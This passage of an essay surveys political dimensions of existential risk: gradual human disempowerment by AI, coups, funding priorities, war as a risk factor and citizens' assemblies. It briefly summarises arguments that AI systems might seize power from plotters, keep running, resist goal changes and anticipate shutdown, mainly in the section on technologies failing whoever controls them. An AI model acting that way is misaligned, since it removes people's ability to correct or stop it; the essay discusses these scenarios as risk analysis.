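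A plotter would also have to trust his AI systems to hand him the power they had seized, and few people would be left who could help him if they did not. This risk may deter some plotters, but it would not reassure anyone else, because a plot that failed this way would leave the AI systems in charge.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that involves no plot and resembles Ord's undesired dystopia. They think economies, cultures and governments do as much as they do for ordinary people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems need people to work, think and obey. We hardly notice this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

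Their argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most work. Companies that keep human workers and managers lose business to companies that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income, so people have less to spend and companies have less reason to serve them. Strikes lose their force.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. They also need fewer human soldiers and officials.
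4. Companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which makes them richer still.
5. In the end, people can no longer obtain resources or change what happens to them, and no longer have the means to reverse this.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. Both figures have been fairly stable for a long time, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think the present system serves people tolerably well. But stable or even rising pay would not prove that people were safe, because in a simplified model the group adapted from work by economists, wages rise in the early years of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything.

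Kulveit and colleagues think tax and labour rules may speed up automation. An employer pays social security contributions for a worker and must provide a safe workplace, but has few such obligations towards software. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take over, which gives employers even more reason to automate.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people could live well on investments or state benefits but would have less and less say in what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

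Culture could change in the same way. A belief or custom that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems produce and pass on most ideas, a destructive ideology could keep spreading after its human followers had failed.

Their account of government builds on Tilly's point that rulers had to bargain with the people who supplied their money and soldiers. They add that states paid for schools because they needed skilled workers. The bargain restrains dictators too, because even they need most people to comply without constant force. If AI can supply the revenue, the administration and the army, a government has much less reason to keep the bargain.

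Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough test. Their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens heavily, and many are autocracies. The Saudi monarchy, for example, has provided generous benefits without holding national elections. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The comparison suggests that the source of a government's money matters, and that institutions can withstand its influence if people build them first. The test is rough because every oil state still needs human soldiers and police, and scholars disagree about how much oil harms democracy.

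Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, reserving some decisions for human beings, taxing income from AI, and making democratic institutions faster and better informed. Making individual AI systems obedient would not be enough, since every company could own perfectly obedient machines and still have to replace its workers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this danger as unintentional and spread across many actors, and therefore places most of the safeguards outside the AI laboratory, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

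A universal income would meet people's needs and prevent absolute disempowerment for as long as the government chose to pay it. But it would do little to preserve their influence or prevent relative disempowerment, because people who depended on the payment would have nothing to withhold if the government cut it.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) finds this decline too smooth. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the same fault that Cremer and Kemp found in the wider field. He makes the same charge against the scenario in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, in which many moderate harms from AI gradually weaken society until it collapses. In both scenarios, each change makes the next more likely, and hardly anything counteracts the decline.

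Jedlička has many historical examples of people resisting new technology to draw on. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts, perhaps between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it. The people losing work this time are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

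Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same course. The European Union regulates employment and technology more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps AI companies under tighter political control. Kulveit and colleagues expect the disempowerment to be global because holdouts will lose to the rest. If Jedlička is right and some countries hold out, they would provide the outside example that Caplan considers the main check on tyranny.

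He proposes separating the "technological singularity", a threshold at which AI advances beyond human control or understanding, from a "social singularity". The second is a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect the first. The social singularity could come years earlier and prevent the technological one from ever happening. Similarly, customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

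Jedlička shows that the path to disempowerment would probably be rougher than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but he doesn't show that the outcome would be different. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and factory owners kept their machines. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because studios still needed writers. Both cases fit the claim that people have influence while others depend on their work. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before any revolt broke out, and by then an automated police force might be able to suppress it.

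The history of resistance therefore matters most for deciding when to act. If people can bargain effectively now but may not be able to later, they should seek legal protections before automation has gone far. Jedlička's criticism makes getting those protections seem more achievable than Kulveit and colleagues imply.

### Future dictators and present rulers

Critics can reply that much of this research focuses more on future dictators than on people who already have dangerous power. The reply fits the older work well. Bostrom imagined future world regimes, Caplan estimated risks over a thousand years, and Althaus and Baumann asked what another Stalin might do with new technology. None of them said much about an American president's existing authority to launch nuclear weapons, which is dangerous even without a coup or a malevolent leader.

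Critics can also object that some of the remedies would give power to people who might abuse it. Bostrom would override national sovereignty, and someone would have to run any test for malevolence. Even Caplan, who is more suspicious of governments than most of the field's critics, would leave companies free to acquire the powers he wants to deny to states.

The complaint about future dictators mostly doesn't apply to Davidson and his co-authors, whose main suspects are heads of state, military leaders and AI company executives who already hold the positions from which they could attempt a coup. It does apply in part to their remedies. A government has to inspect the companies to detect a secret loyalty, and the inspections could give a president the access needed for a coup of his own. Having several institutions watch one another works well where they are independent, but it would have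 achieved little in Hungary, where one party controlled enough of parliament to rewrite the constitution.

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to supplying the missing theory of the state. They explain why governments treat people well, why even dictators accept limits, and what would cause either to stop. Their argument does not depend on a villain, so critics cannot accuse them of fearing only future villains. Davidson and his co-authors have no comparable account of why rulers behave well in ordinary times.

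Kulveit and colleagues say only that present systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they state in a footnote that they aren't asking whether these systems are ethical or just. One of their examples is a customer in a rich country who can reliably buy coffee because many people have worked to supply it. They acknowledge that the coffee trade has problems. The farmer who grew the beans has far less money than the customer, and therefore far less influence on what the economy produces. If policymakers only preserved human influence as it is today, the farmer would still have very little.

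## The case for putting technical work before political reform

Kulveit and colleagues argue that obedient machines would not be enough to keep people in charge. Many researchers would answer that nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful machine obedient, and that finding out is more urgent than settling who should own it. They can argue similarly about other dangers, since a vaccine protects people under any system of government. Researchers can defend the field's priorities this way and still think politics is important, because their claim is that a small group with limited money will reduce existential risk more through technical work than by trying to reform governments.

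### What an extra $10 million achieves

Part of the case is that additional effort achieves less as a field fills up, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives childhood vaccination as an example. In the 2000s, extending vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300. Large funders have since taken up most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

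80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns this idea into a method. Coefficient Giving created the method, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. It has three factors:

- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem.
- Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort they put into it.
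- Neglectedness is how little money or labour the problem already receives.

Multiplying the factors together gives the good that an extra dollar does. If two problems are otherwise equal but one is ten times as neglected, an extra dollar spent on that one does ten times as much good.

The method usually assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Suppose a technical field receives $100 million a year and a political one $10 billion, and that a doubling would solve 10 per cent of either problem. A donor has $10 million to give. In the technical field this is a 10 per cent increase, or log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 doublings, which would solve about 1.4 per cent of the problem. In the political field it is a 0.1 per cent increase, or log₂ 1.001 ≈ 0.0014 doublings, which would solve about 0.014 per cent. The technical grant does about 95 times as much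 good, unless the political problem matters more or is easier to solve.

Being easier to change will seldom make up the difference, because tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100 between problems, according to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post starts with a problem that has a 10 per cent chance of being solved when resources double. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. A problem ten times easier would be solved completely by one doubling. Few problems lie outside these limits. To cancel a 95-fold disadvantage, the political problem would have to be close to the easy limit and the technical problem close to the hard one.

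The post makes an exception for problems that nobody has a plan for attacking. A commenter pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has worked on AI safety since the 2000s, thought the central problem in that field was one of them.

The calculation also depends on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could exploit this. Politics is a very broad problem. Suppose that within the $10 billion political field, only $10 million goes to changing who may order a nuclear launch. Another $10 million would double that effort and solve 10 per cent of the problem, about seven times the share that the same sum solves in the technical field. If the two problems matter equally, the political grant is the better one, even though the same method favoured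 technical work over politics as a whole.

80,000 Hours applies the method to war in a similar way. Its *Great power conflict* reports that thousands of people in governments, think tanks and universities already work on the subject, but that experts who understand both geopolitics and advanced AI are badly needed.

The assumption of logarithmic returns also fits some political work poorly. *Against neglectedness* objects that neglectedness is misleading where effort achieves little until the work is complete. A bill that falls one vote short changes nothing, however much its supporters spent. If nobody knows whether success will take $1 million or $1 billion, each doubling of spending may still have about the same chance of being the decisive one. But a campaigner who knows that a bill is two votes short has better information, and a further $1 million could be worth more than all the money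 spent before it. In the discussion of the tractability post, one reader called the logarithmic assumption an "ignorance prior", meaning a starting guess for someone who knows nothing about how a particular problem works.

### Technologies that would fail whoever controlled them

Some researchers put technical questions first because they think a flawed technology will fail no matter who controls it, just as a badly designed bridge will fall whether a city or a company owns it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a similar claim about AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their thesis: OpenAI and other major companies are trying to build machines smarter than people at everything, and if they succeed, life on Earth will end.

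The argument starts from how developers make modern AI. They train a system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual next step, which is that whatever a system's ultimate goal, it will be better able to achieve it if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents anyone from changing that goal. A system much more intelligent than people could anticipate their attempts to switch it off.

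On the view that technical work should come first, an elected parliament would lose control of a superintelligent AI just as a dictator would. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find the same idea in a 2025 MIRI text, according to which the governments, armies or laboratories that controlled such a system would briefly gain great power, but the system would eventually hold that power. If that is right, replacing shareholders with workers or voters would not make superintelligent AI any safer.

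How much it matters who owns a superintelligence depends partly on a technical forecast of whether anyone could control it. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it would escape control will expect the choice of owner to affect the outcome in only one case in ten, while someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent will expect it to matter in nine. Critics who treat AI as mainly a question of who profits from it are assuming something like the lower figure, and they ought to defend that assumption.

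But the argument does not support putting technical work first. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect researchers to solve the problem in time, so they want governments to stop everyone from building such a machine. MIRI likewise calls for an international halt or strict limits, a far more ambitious political demand than most of the field's critics make.

Control also matters before the machine exists. A government that expects even a brief advantage has a reason to race its rivals, and whether it does so depends on who runs it and who can stop them. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord says the builders of an AI system may not be trying to give it humane goals, because they may care more about "winning wars or maximising profits". A better technique for controlling AI would not help if they chose not to use it.

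### Keeping allies in both parties

Researchers in a small field also have to consider whom they offend. The American Senate can approve a treaty only with a two-thirds majority, which neither party normally has alone, so an arms-control expert who becomes identified with one party may lose votes that a treaty needs. In 1991 the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar proposed paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. The Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8, and the programme deactivated more than 7,600 warheads. Experts who had also campaigned for something like Kemp's $10 million limit on personal wealth would probably have found fewer Republicans willing to listen.

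The field's best-known venture into party politics went badly. In 2022 a political committee funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a researcher who wanted to prevent pandemics, in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Flynn lost by a wide margin, and much of the press coverage was about the cryptocurrency money. This is only one case, and the donor may have done more harm than the party label.

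Political work need not be partisan. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to keep states from regulating AI for ten years. Staying out of politics also does not guarantee that a subject will remain uncontroversial. Vaccination became much more partisan in the United States during Covid-19, though hardly any vaccine researchers wanted that.

Avoiding partisan causes also has a drawback that its supporters tend to overlook. If researchers drop every subject on which the parties disagree, either party can remove a subject from the research agenda by taking a side on it. That would give politicians the power over the agenda that Lukes described, perhaps without their noticing. Avoiding partisan causes is sensible for an organisation that needs votes from both parties for a particular law, but it is a poor rule for deciding what a whole field may study.

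### Srinivasan's criticism and Berkey's reply

Effective altruists faced the charge of ignoring politics before existential-risk studies did. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of a book by MacAskill, Srinivasan complained that the movement does not try to understand "how power works, except to better align itself with it". She wrote that MacAskill recommended bed nets against malaria but did not address deeper sources of misery such as debt, war and the exploitation of labour.

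Srinivasan granted that nothing in the method stops people committed to doing the most good from supporting anti-capitalist revolution, but she doubted that calculation could lead them to it. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He used the record of earlier students on the same course to put the odds of becoming a member of parliament at one in thirty, estimated the resources that a member controls, and valued the attempt at £8 million. A would-be revolutionary has no such record and would have to estimate the value of a society unlike any that exists. Srinivasan concluded that the more political a problem is, the less the method adds to ordinary judgement.

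Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replied that no version of this criticism is both plausible and incompatible with effective altruism. If critics mean that reforming institutions would do more good than handing out bed nets, effective altruists can agree as soon as the evidence supports it, and Berkey allows that they should perhaps be spending most of their time and money on reform. If critics mean instead that people should work for reform even when it has almost no chance of succeeding and they could certainly help someone in another way, their claim is much harder to believe. Knowledge at Wharton introduced an interview with Berkey by asking whether a battlefield doctor shouldn't treat a wounded soldier instead of just protesting against the war.

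Berkey adds that successful reforms often come too late for people suffering now. Someone who stops providing bed nets to work for fairer institutions is therefore helping different people rather than the same people more thoroughly.

He also argues that effective altruists who fund work on existential risk already accept a small chance of doing enormous good, so they cannot reject a political campaign merely because it will probably fail. Critics who favour such campaigns for their small chance of enormous good will find it hard to dismiss work on extinction as far-fetched.

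Berkey shows that effective altruists can support systemic change, but not that they consider it fairly. Srinivasan's objection was mostly about their practice, and Berkey concedes that much of the movement's publicity suggests a preference for direct aid. *Must do better*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*, attributes this practice to the movement's method. It argues that deep poverty has structural causes, which people will miss if they divide the world into single issues. A donor who compares malaria, prisons and pandemics one at a time may never ask whether the same government is making all three worse.

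### How a war can count as an existential risk

Ord restores some of these connections by distinguishing direct risks from risk factors. A direct risk, such as an engineered pandemic, could itself destroy humanity or its potential, while a risk factor makes such a disaster more likely. A war between great powers is a risk factor because it might lead governments to restart biological weapons programmes, deploy untested AI and stop cooperating against disease.

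Suppose a war between great powers has a 20 per cent chance of happening this century and would raise existential risk by ten percentage points. The war then contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points of existential risk, even if the fighting itself could never kill everyone. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* puts the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers before 2100 at about 35 per cent. At that probability, the contribution would be 3.5 points.

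In *The Precipice*, Ord similarly guessed that about a tenth of existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight. He put the total risk at one in six, so war would account for about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the direct risks on his list.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, in percentage points |
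|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3.3 |
| Great-power war, as a risk factor | about 1.7 |
| Nuclear war | about 0.1 |
| Climate change | about 0.1 |
| Natural pandemics | about 0.01 |

The war row overlaps with the others, because a war would do its damage partly through weapons, pathogens and AI. The rows therefore don't add up to a total.

Researchers who accept these figures can still argue that politics is too crowded a field, though not that it is too small a problem. A risk factor worth 2 points is 20 times as large as a direct risk worth 0.1. But if the political field is so crowded that an extra dollar there solves only a ninety-fifth as large a share of the problem as a dollar spent on technical work, the technical grant still does nearly five times as much good.

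Belfield, who defends longtermism, gives politics a larger role. He thinks efforts to prevent existential catastrophe should focus on states and companies, because state militaries and large companies have created most of the dangers so far. He suggests that the right policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 per cent.

Cremer and Kemp object that the division between direct risks and risk factors rests on speculation. To call war a mere factor, a researcher has to know which later event would end humanity, and nobody has ever observed a human extinction. Ord lists nuclear war as a direct risk, but most of its victims might starve after smoke ruined harvests around the world. One could then call the war a factor and the famine the direct cause. If researchers treat factors as background, the label can also affect which problem gets studied.

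The labels do not affect the calculation if one asks only how much total risk would disappear along with a particular cause, as Ord did about war. The objection is stronger against the numbers. Nobody measured the ten points in the example, and 80,000 Hours puts the chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent, a 40-fold range. But Ord's 10 per cent for AI is also a guess. Uncertainty this large is a reason to distrust any exact ranking of technical and political problems, including one that puts politics first.

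### Problems that resist measurement

Even an impartial user of the method may come to favour work whose results are easiest to measure. A laboratory can report how many pathogens a new filter stops, but someone who spends ten years trying to persuade officers to oppose sole launch authority may have nothing to report until the law changes, and even then several other groups will claim credit for the change.

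80,000 Hours tells readers not to limit themselves to programmes with rigorous evidence, because that would rule out research and advocacy, which have been among the most powerful ways to make a difference. It also treats a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a certain 10 per cent reduction in it. These are good rules, but an applicant for a political grant still has to guess the chance of success, and a cautious donor can always find a reason for a lower estimate.

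Technical work need not crowd out other concerns in public debate. Swoboda and colleagues examined the common claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They found no evidence that such talk had caused the boom in AI investment, which the success of ChatGPT explained more simply, and they noted that more money could support work on both present and future problems. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but their reasoning about public debate is sound. It does not extend to a foundation's budget, where a dollar spent on one grant is not available for another.

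### Technical solutions that nobody adopts

A safety device protects people only if someone decides to use it. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe to prevent unauthorized use. Engineers later built similar protection into land-based missiles in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that commanders who worried about delay set the code to eight zeros and left it that way until 1977, though the air force denies this.

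Technical progress can also remove an obstacle to an agreement. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, largely because Washington and Moscow could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a bomb from an earthquake. Seismologists became much better at telling the two apart, and in 1996 governments were able to draw up a treaty banning all nuclear tests. This is a strong argument for doing technical work early. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has still not come into force.

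*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes catastrophes that technical safety work might not prevent. It classifies the ways AI might kill nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends the killing: no one, a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. In its example of killing by states, leaders program fleets of drones to attack automatically if an enemy crosses a "red line", then tighten the rules to look tough in negotiations. One violation sets off an attack, which sets off another, and leaders who want to stop are afraid of seeming weak. The drones follow their programming, so making them more obedient would not prevent the war.

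In another scenario, a robotics company comes into armed conflict with governments and releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine. Here too, the danger comes from how people choose to use machines that work properly.

Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no solutions. They observe that preventing these outcomes requires someone, or many people, to hold the power to prevent them, but they leave the question of who should hold it outside the scope of their paper. A short paper can reasonably stop there, and they state what they have left out. But at least two of their five categories concern the conduct of governments and companies, so a field that always stopped there would leave some of its own scenarios without a remedy.

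### The turn to policy, 2024 to 2026

Several organisations known for technical research have since moved into politics, MIRI most of all. In January 2024, after about two decades of mostly theoretical research, it announced that it would put policy and public communication before research, because it thought work on controlling AI was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its researchers later drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the training of powerful AI and track the chips needed for it.

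Others took up lobbying and public campaigns. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. The governor vetoed it but signed a milder transparency law a year later. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had funded technical AI safety research since 2015, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

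Money for elections followed in late 2025, when two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave the group's political arm $20 million in February 2026. A rival committee, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already raised more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation. Together these sums are little more than the $100 million in the example's technical field, so they do not suggest that AI policy is nearly as crowded as the example's $10 billion political field.

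These prominent cases don't show what the whole field does, and they did not displace technical work. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety in early 2025. Nearly all the cases come from AI, where politicians became much more interested after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

The change comes mostly from applying the old method to new estimates of tractability, rather than from accepting the critics' view. MIRI became more pessimistic about the technical problem, and new political interest made laws seem easier to win. The organisations' demands still concern what companies may build much more than who should govern. MIRI's draft agreement would require inspectors with access to the world's large data centres, and its researchers concentrated on how those inspectors could detect cheating rather than on how citizens could overrule the inspectors.

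## Citizens' assemblies and other democratic controls on catastrophic risk

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to be able to overrule experts. They propose that researchers put policies against existential risk before deliberative assemblies, whose members are usually chosen by lottery, and then wait for a wider group of citizens to approve the policies. Unlike poll respondents, assembly members hear evidence and argue for days or months before they decide.

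Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for democratic control. First, humanity's future is a common concern, so excluding anyone's views requires a compelling argument. Second, diverse groups judge difficult questions better than a wise few. Third, voters block extreme measures, because they are unlikely to tolerate a policy that could kill a large part of the electorate. It is hard to imagine a varied group of citizens agreeing to sacrifice a billion living people for a minuscule improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilisation.

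The appeal to common concern would hold even if the public judged badly, just as patients may refuse a treatment their doctors recommend. But it doesn't settle which public should decide. If American voters approved a risky technology, Peruvians would share the danger without getting a vote. The claims about good judgement and extreme measures are empirical, and the evidence for both is mixed.

### Hong and Page's problem-solvers

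The claim about judgement goes back to Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The political theorist Hélène Landemore used their result to argue that inclusive democracies will, on average, choose better than any small elite.

In Hong and Page's computer model, 2,000 points form a ring. Each point is a possible answer, with a random score for how good it is. A problem-solver is a list of three step lengths, such as 3, 8 and 2. It checks the point three places ahead and moves there if the score is higher, then does the same with eight and two, and repeats this until no step leads to a higher score. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped.

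Grim, Singer and colleagues reran the model in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. Groups of nine randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.82 points, against 92.53 for the nine solvers that did best alone, and the random group scored higher in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. The best individual solvers tend to use the same few step lengths, so they get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a problem has four possible answers, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ann can improve a 25-point answer to 50 and a 75-point answer to 100, but she gets stuck at 50. Ben can only improve a 50-point answer to 75. Averaged across the four starting answers, Ann reaches 75 points and Ben about 69. Two people like Ann would still get stuck at 50, but Ann and Ben together always reach 100.

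The theorem holds only under these conditions:

- Nobody working alone always finds the best answer.
- Nobody ever makes an answer worse.
- Whenever an answer is imperfect, someone in the pool can improve it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- Everybody scores the answers in the same way.

### Objections to the theorem

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the "diversity trumps ability" theorem was false as stated, because it also requires that no two answers have the same score. She argued that the corrected theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. If someone in the pool can always improve an imperfect answer, the pool will reach the best one and so do better than any person who sometimes fails alone.

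The theorem also needs unlimited copies of each solver. With a pool of six, the comparison might be between 50 solvers drawn at random and the best 50 out of 10,000 draws, which would almost certainly be copies of the same solver. No government has to choose between groups like these. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median random group, so diversity of that kind doesn't explain why random groups do well.

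Grim and colleagues questioned whether the best solvers in the model count as experts. A solver that does well on one random ring usually does badly on the next, so its success is mostly luck. When they made neighbouring points more alike, skill on one ring carried over to others, and groups of the best solvers beat random groups. When they then allowed a wider range of step lengths, the random groups won again. In another version, where all members proposed answers at once and the group took the best one, mixed groups of experts and non-experts did best.

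Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, point out that the random ring represents a problem that nobody understands. A defender could argue that the distant future is such a problem, but the model also assumes that everyone recognises a better answer on reaching it. That assumption fails for extinction risk, because nobody can check whether a policy has lowered the risk from 2 per cent to 1.

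In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) objects to the theorem's assumption that everybody scores the answers alike, since people in a democracy disagree about values as well as methods. This is a problem for Cremer and Kemp, whose main complaint about the field is that most people don't share its picture of a good future. Romaniega also proved a rival theorem, in which ability beats diversity, by letting one member of the diverse group make a single kind of mistake and letting members disagree. Both theorems follow from their assumptions, so neither can show which assumptions fit a parliament or a research institute. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reasonably concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

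### The error of an average

People often cite the theorem together with a separate identity about averages, which is always true:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the individual guesses and their mean. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 6, 12 and 15. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The mean guess is 11, and the guesses lie 5, 1 and 4 away from it, so the diversity is (25 + 1 + 16) ÷ 3 = 14. The group's squared error is therefore 15 − 14 = 1, which is correct because the mean guess is off by one.

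More diversity can come with more error. If the last person guesses 21 instead of 15, both the group's diversity and its error rise. Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page made roughly the mistake of concluding that more diversity always means less error.

| Guesses | Mean guess | Average squared error | Diversity | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 15 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 6, 12, 21 | 13 | 47 | 38 | 9 |

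The identity guarantees that the squared error of a group's mean is no larger than its members' average squared error. The group can still do worse than a good expert, who might have guessed 10.5. The identity also applies only to numerical estimates, such as the chance of a pandemic, and not to a choice between banning a technology and licensing it.

### Ireland and France

Assemblies have a practical record that doesn't depend on these models. Kemp cites Ireland's assembly on abortion as an example of how including more people can produce better laws. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge as chair. A polling company recruited the citizens to match the population by age, sex, region and social class. After five weekends on the subject, 64 per cent of the members who voted supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee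 reviewed the proposal, and in a 2018 referendum about 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. A law passed that December allows abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of a later assembly, though the government had changed the assembly's wording.

France's climate convention met from October 2019 to June 2020, after protests had forced the government to drop a rise in fuel tax. Its organisers called randomly generated telephone numbers to find 150 members. President Macron asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The members made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and the government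 weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. According to the environmental news site Reporterre, the government adopted only about a tenth of the proposals unchanged. The members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

The Irish assembly's question had a clear answer and the constitution required a referendum on it, while the French members produced a long programme from which ministers could choose the parts they liked. A plan to reduce catastrophic risk would probably be more like the French programme, so what a government promises before an assembly meets matters a great deal.

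### The first global assembly

In 2021 a group of civil society organisations ran the first citizens' assembly for the whole world. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), they used NASA's population data to pick 100 points on the globe, with more points where more people live. Organisations near each point knocked on doors and approached people in the street. The organisers then chose 100 members from this pool who matched the world's population by age, gender, education and views on climate change. UNA-UK, which campaigns for the United Nations in Britain, says 70 per cent of the members earned $10 a day or less.

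The Global Assembly's members met online for 68 hours and wrote the *People’s Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*. Among other things, they asked for citizens to help enforce the Paris climate agreement and for a law making severe environmental destruction a crime. Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence*, report that neither the UN climate summit in Glasgow nor any government formally endorsed the declaration, although the UN Secretary-General praised the assembly. The organisers presented the declaration on the summit's first day, long after governments had settled their negotiating positions. Before the meetings, about 70 per cent of members expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference, and this fell to a little over half after the summit.

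The assembly is also a modest test of the claim that diverse groups think more widely. Its members were far more varied than any government delegation, yet Conway-Lamb and colleagues found a narrower range of views in the assembly's discussions than in the wider public debate. Nobody denied climate change, and hardly anyone raised radical ideas such as ending economic growth. This may be partly because the organisers and their scientific advisers had concentrated on what people could do in the short term. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) identified other obstacles, including poor internet access, dependence on English, and members who thought their job was to learn rather than to deliberate.

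A hundred people are also a very small sample of eight billion. In a purely random draw, a group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of getting no member. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* explains that the organisers of a second global assembly, on food and climate, partly corrected for this by giving slightly more places to regions threatened by climate change. Its 105 members came from 60 countries and territories, according to the Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*, and finished their work in March 2026. They wanted farming communities at the centre of any change to the food system, but it is too early to say whether governments will act on their proposals.

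### Assemblies and surveys on AI

Interest has since turned to AI. For a 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center in Lausanne started with 7,000 random addresses from the national statistics office, and 40 people took part. Their 20 proposals, summarised in the center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, focus on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. Human control is relevant to catastrophic risk, but privacy and transparency mostly concern AI's effects on daily life.

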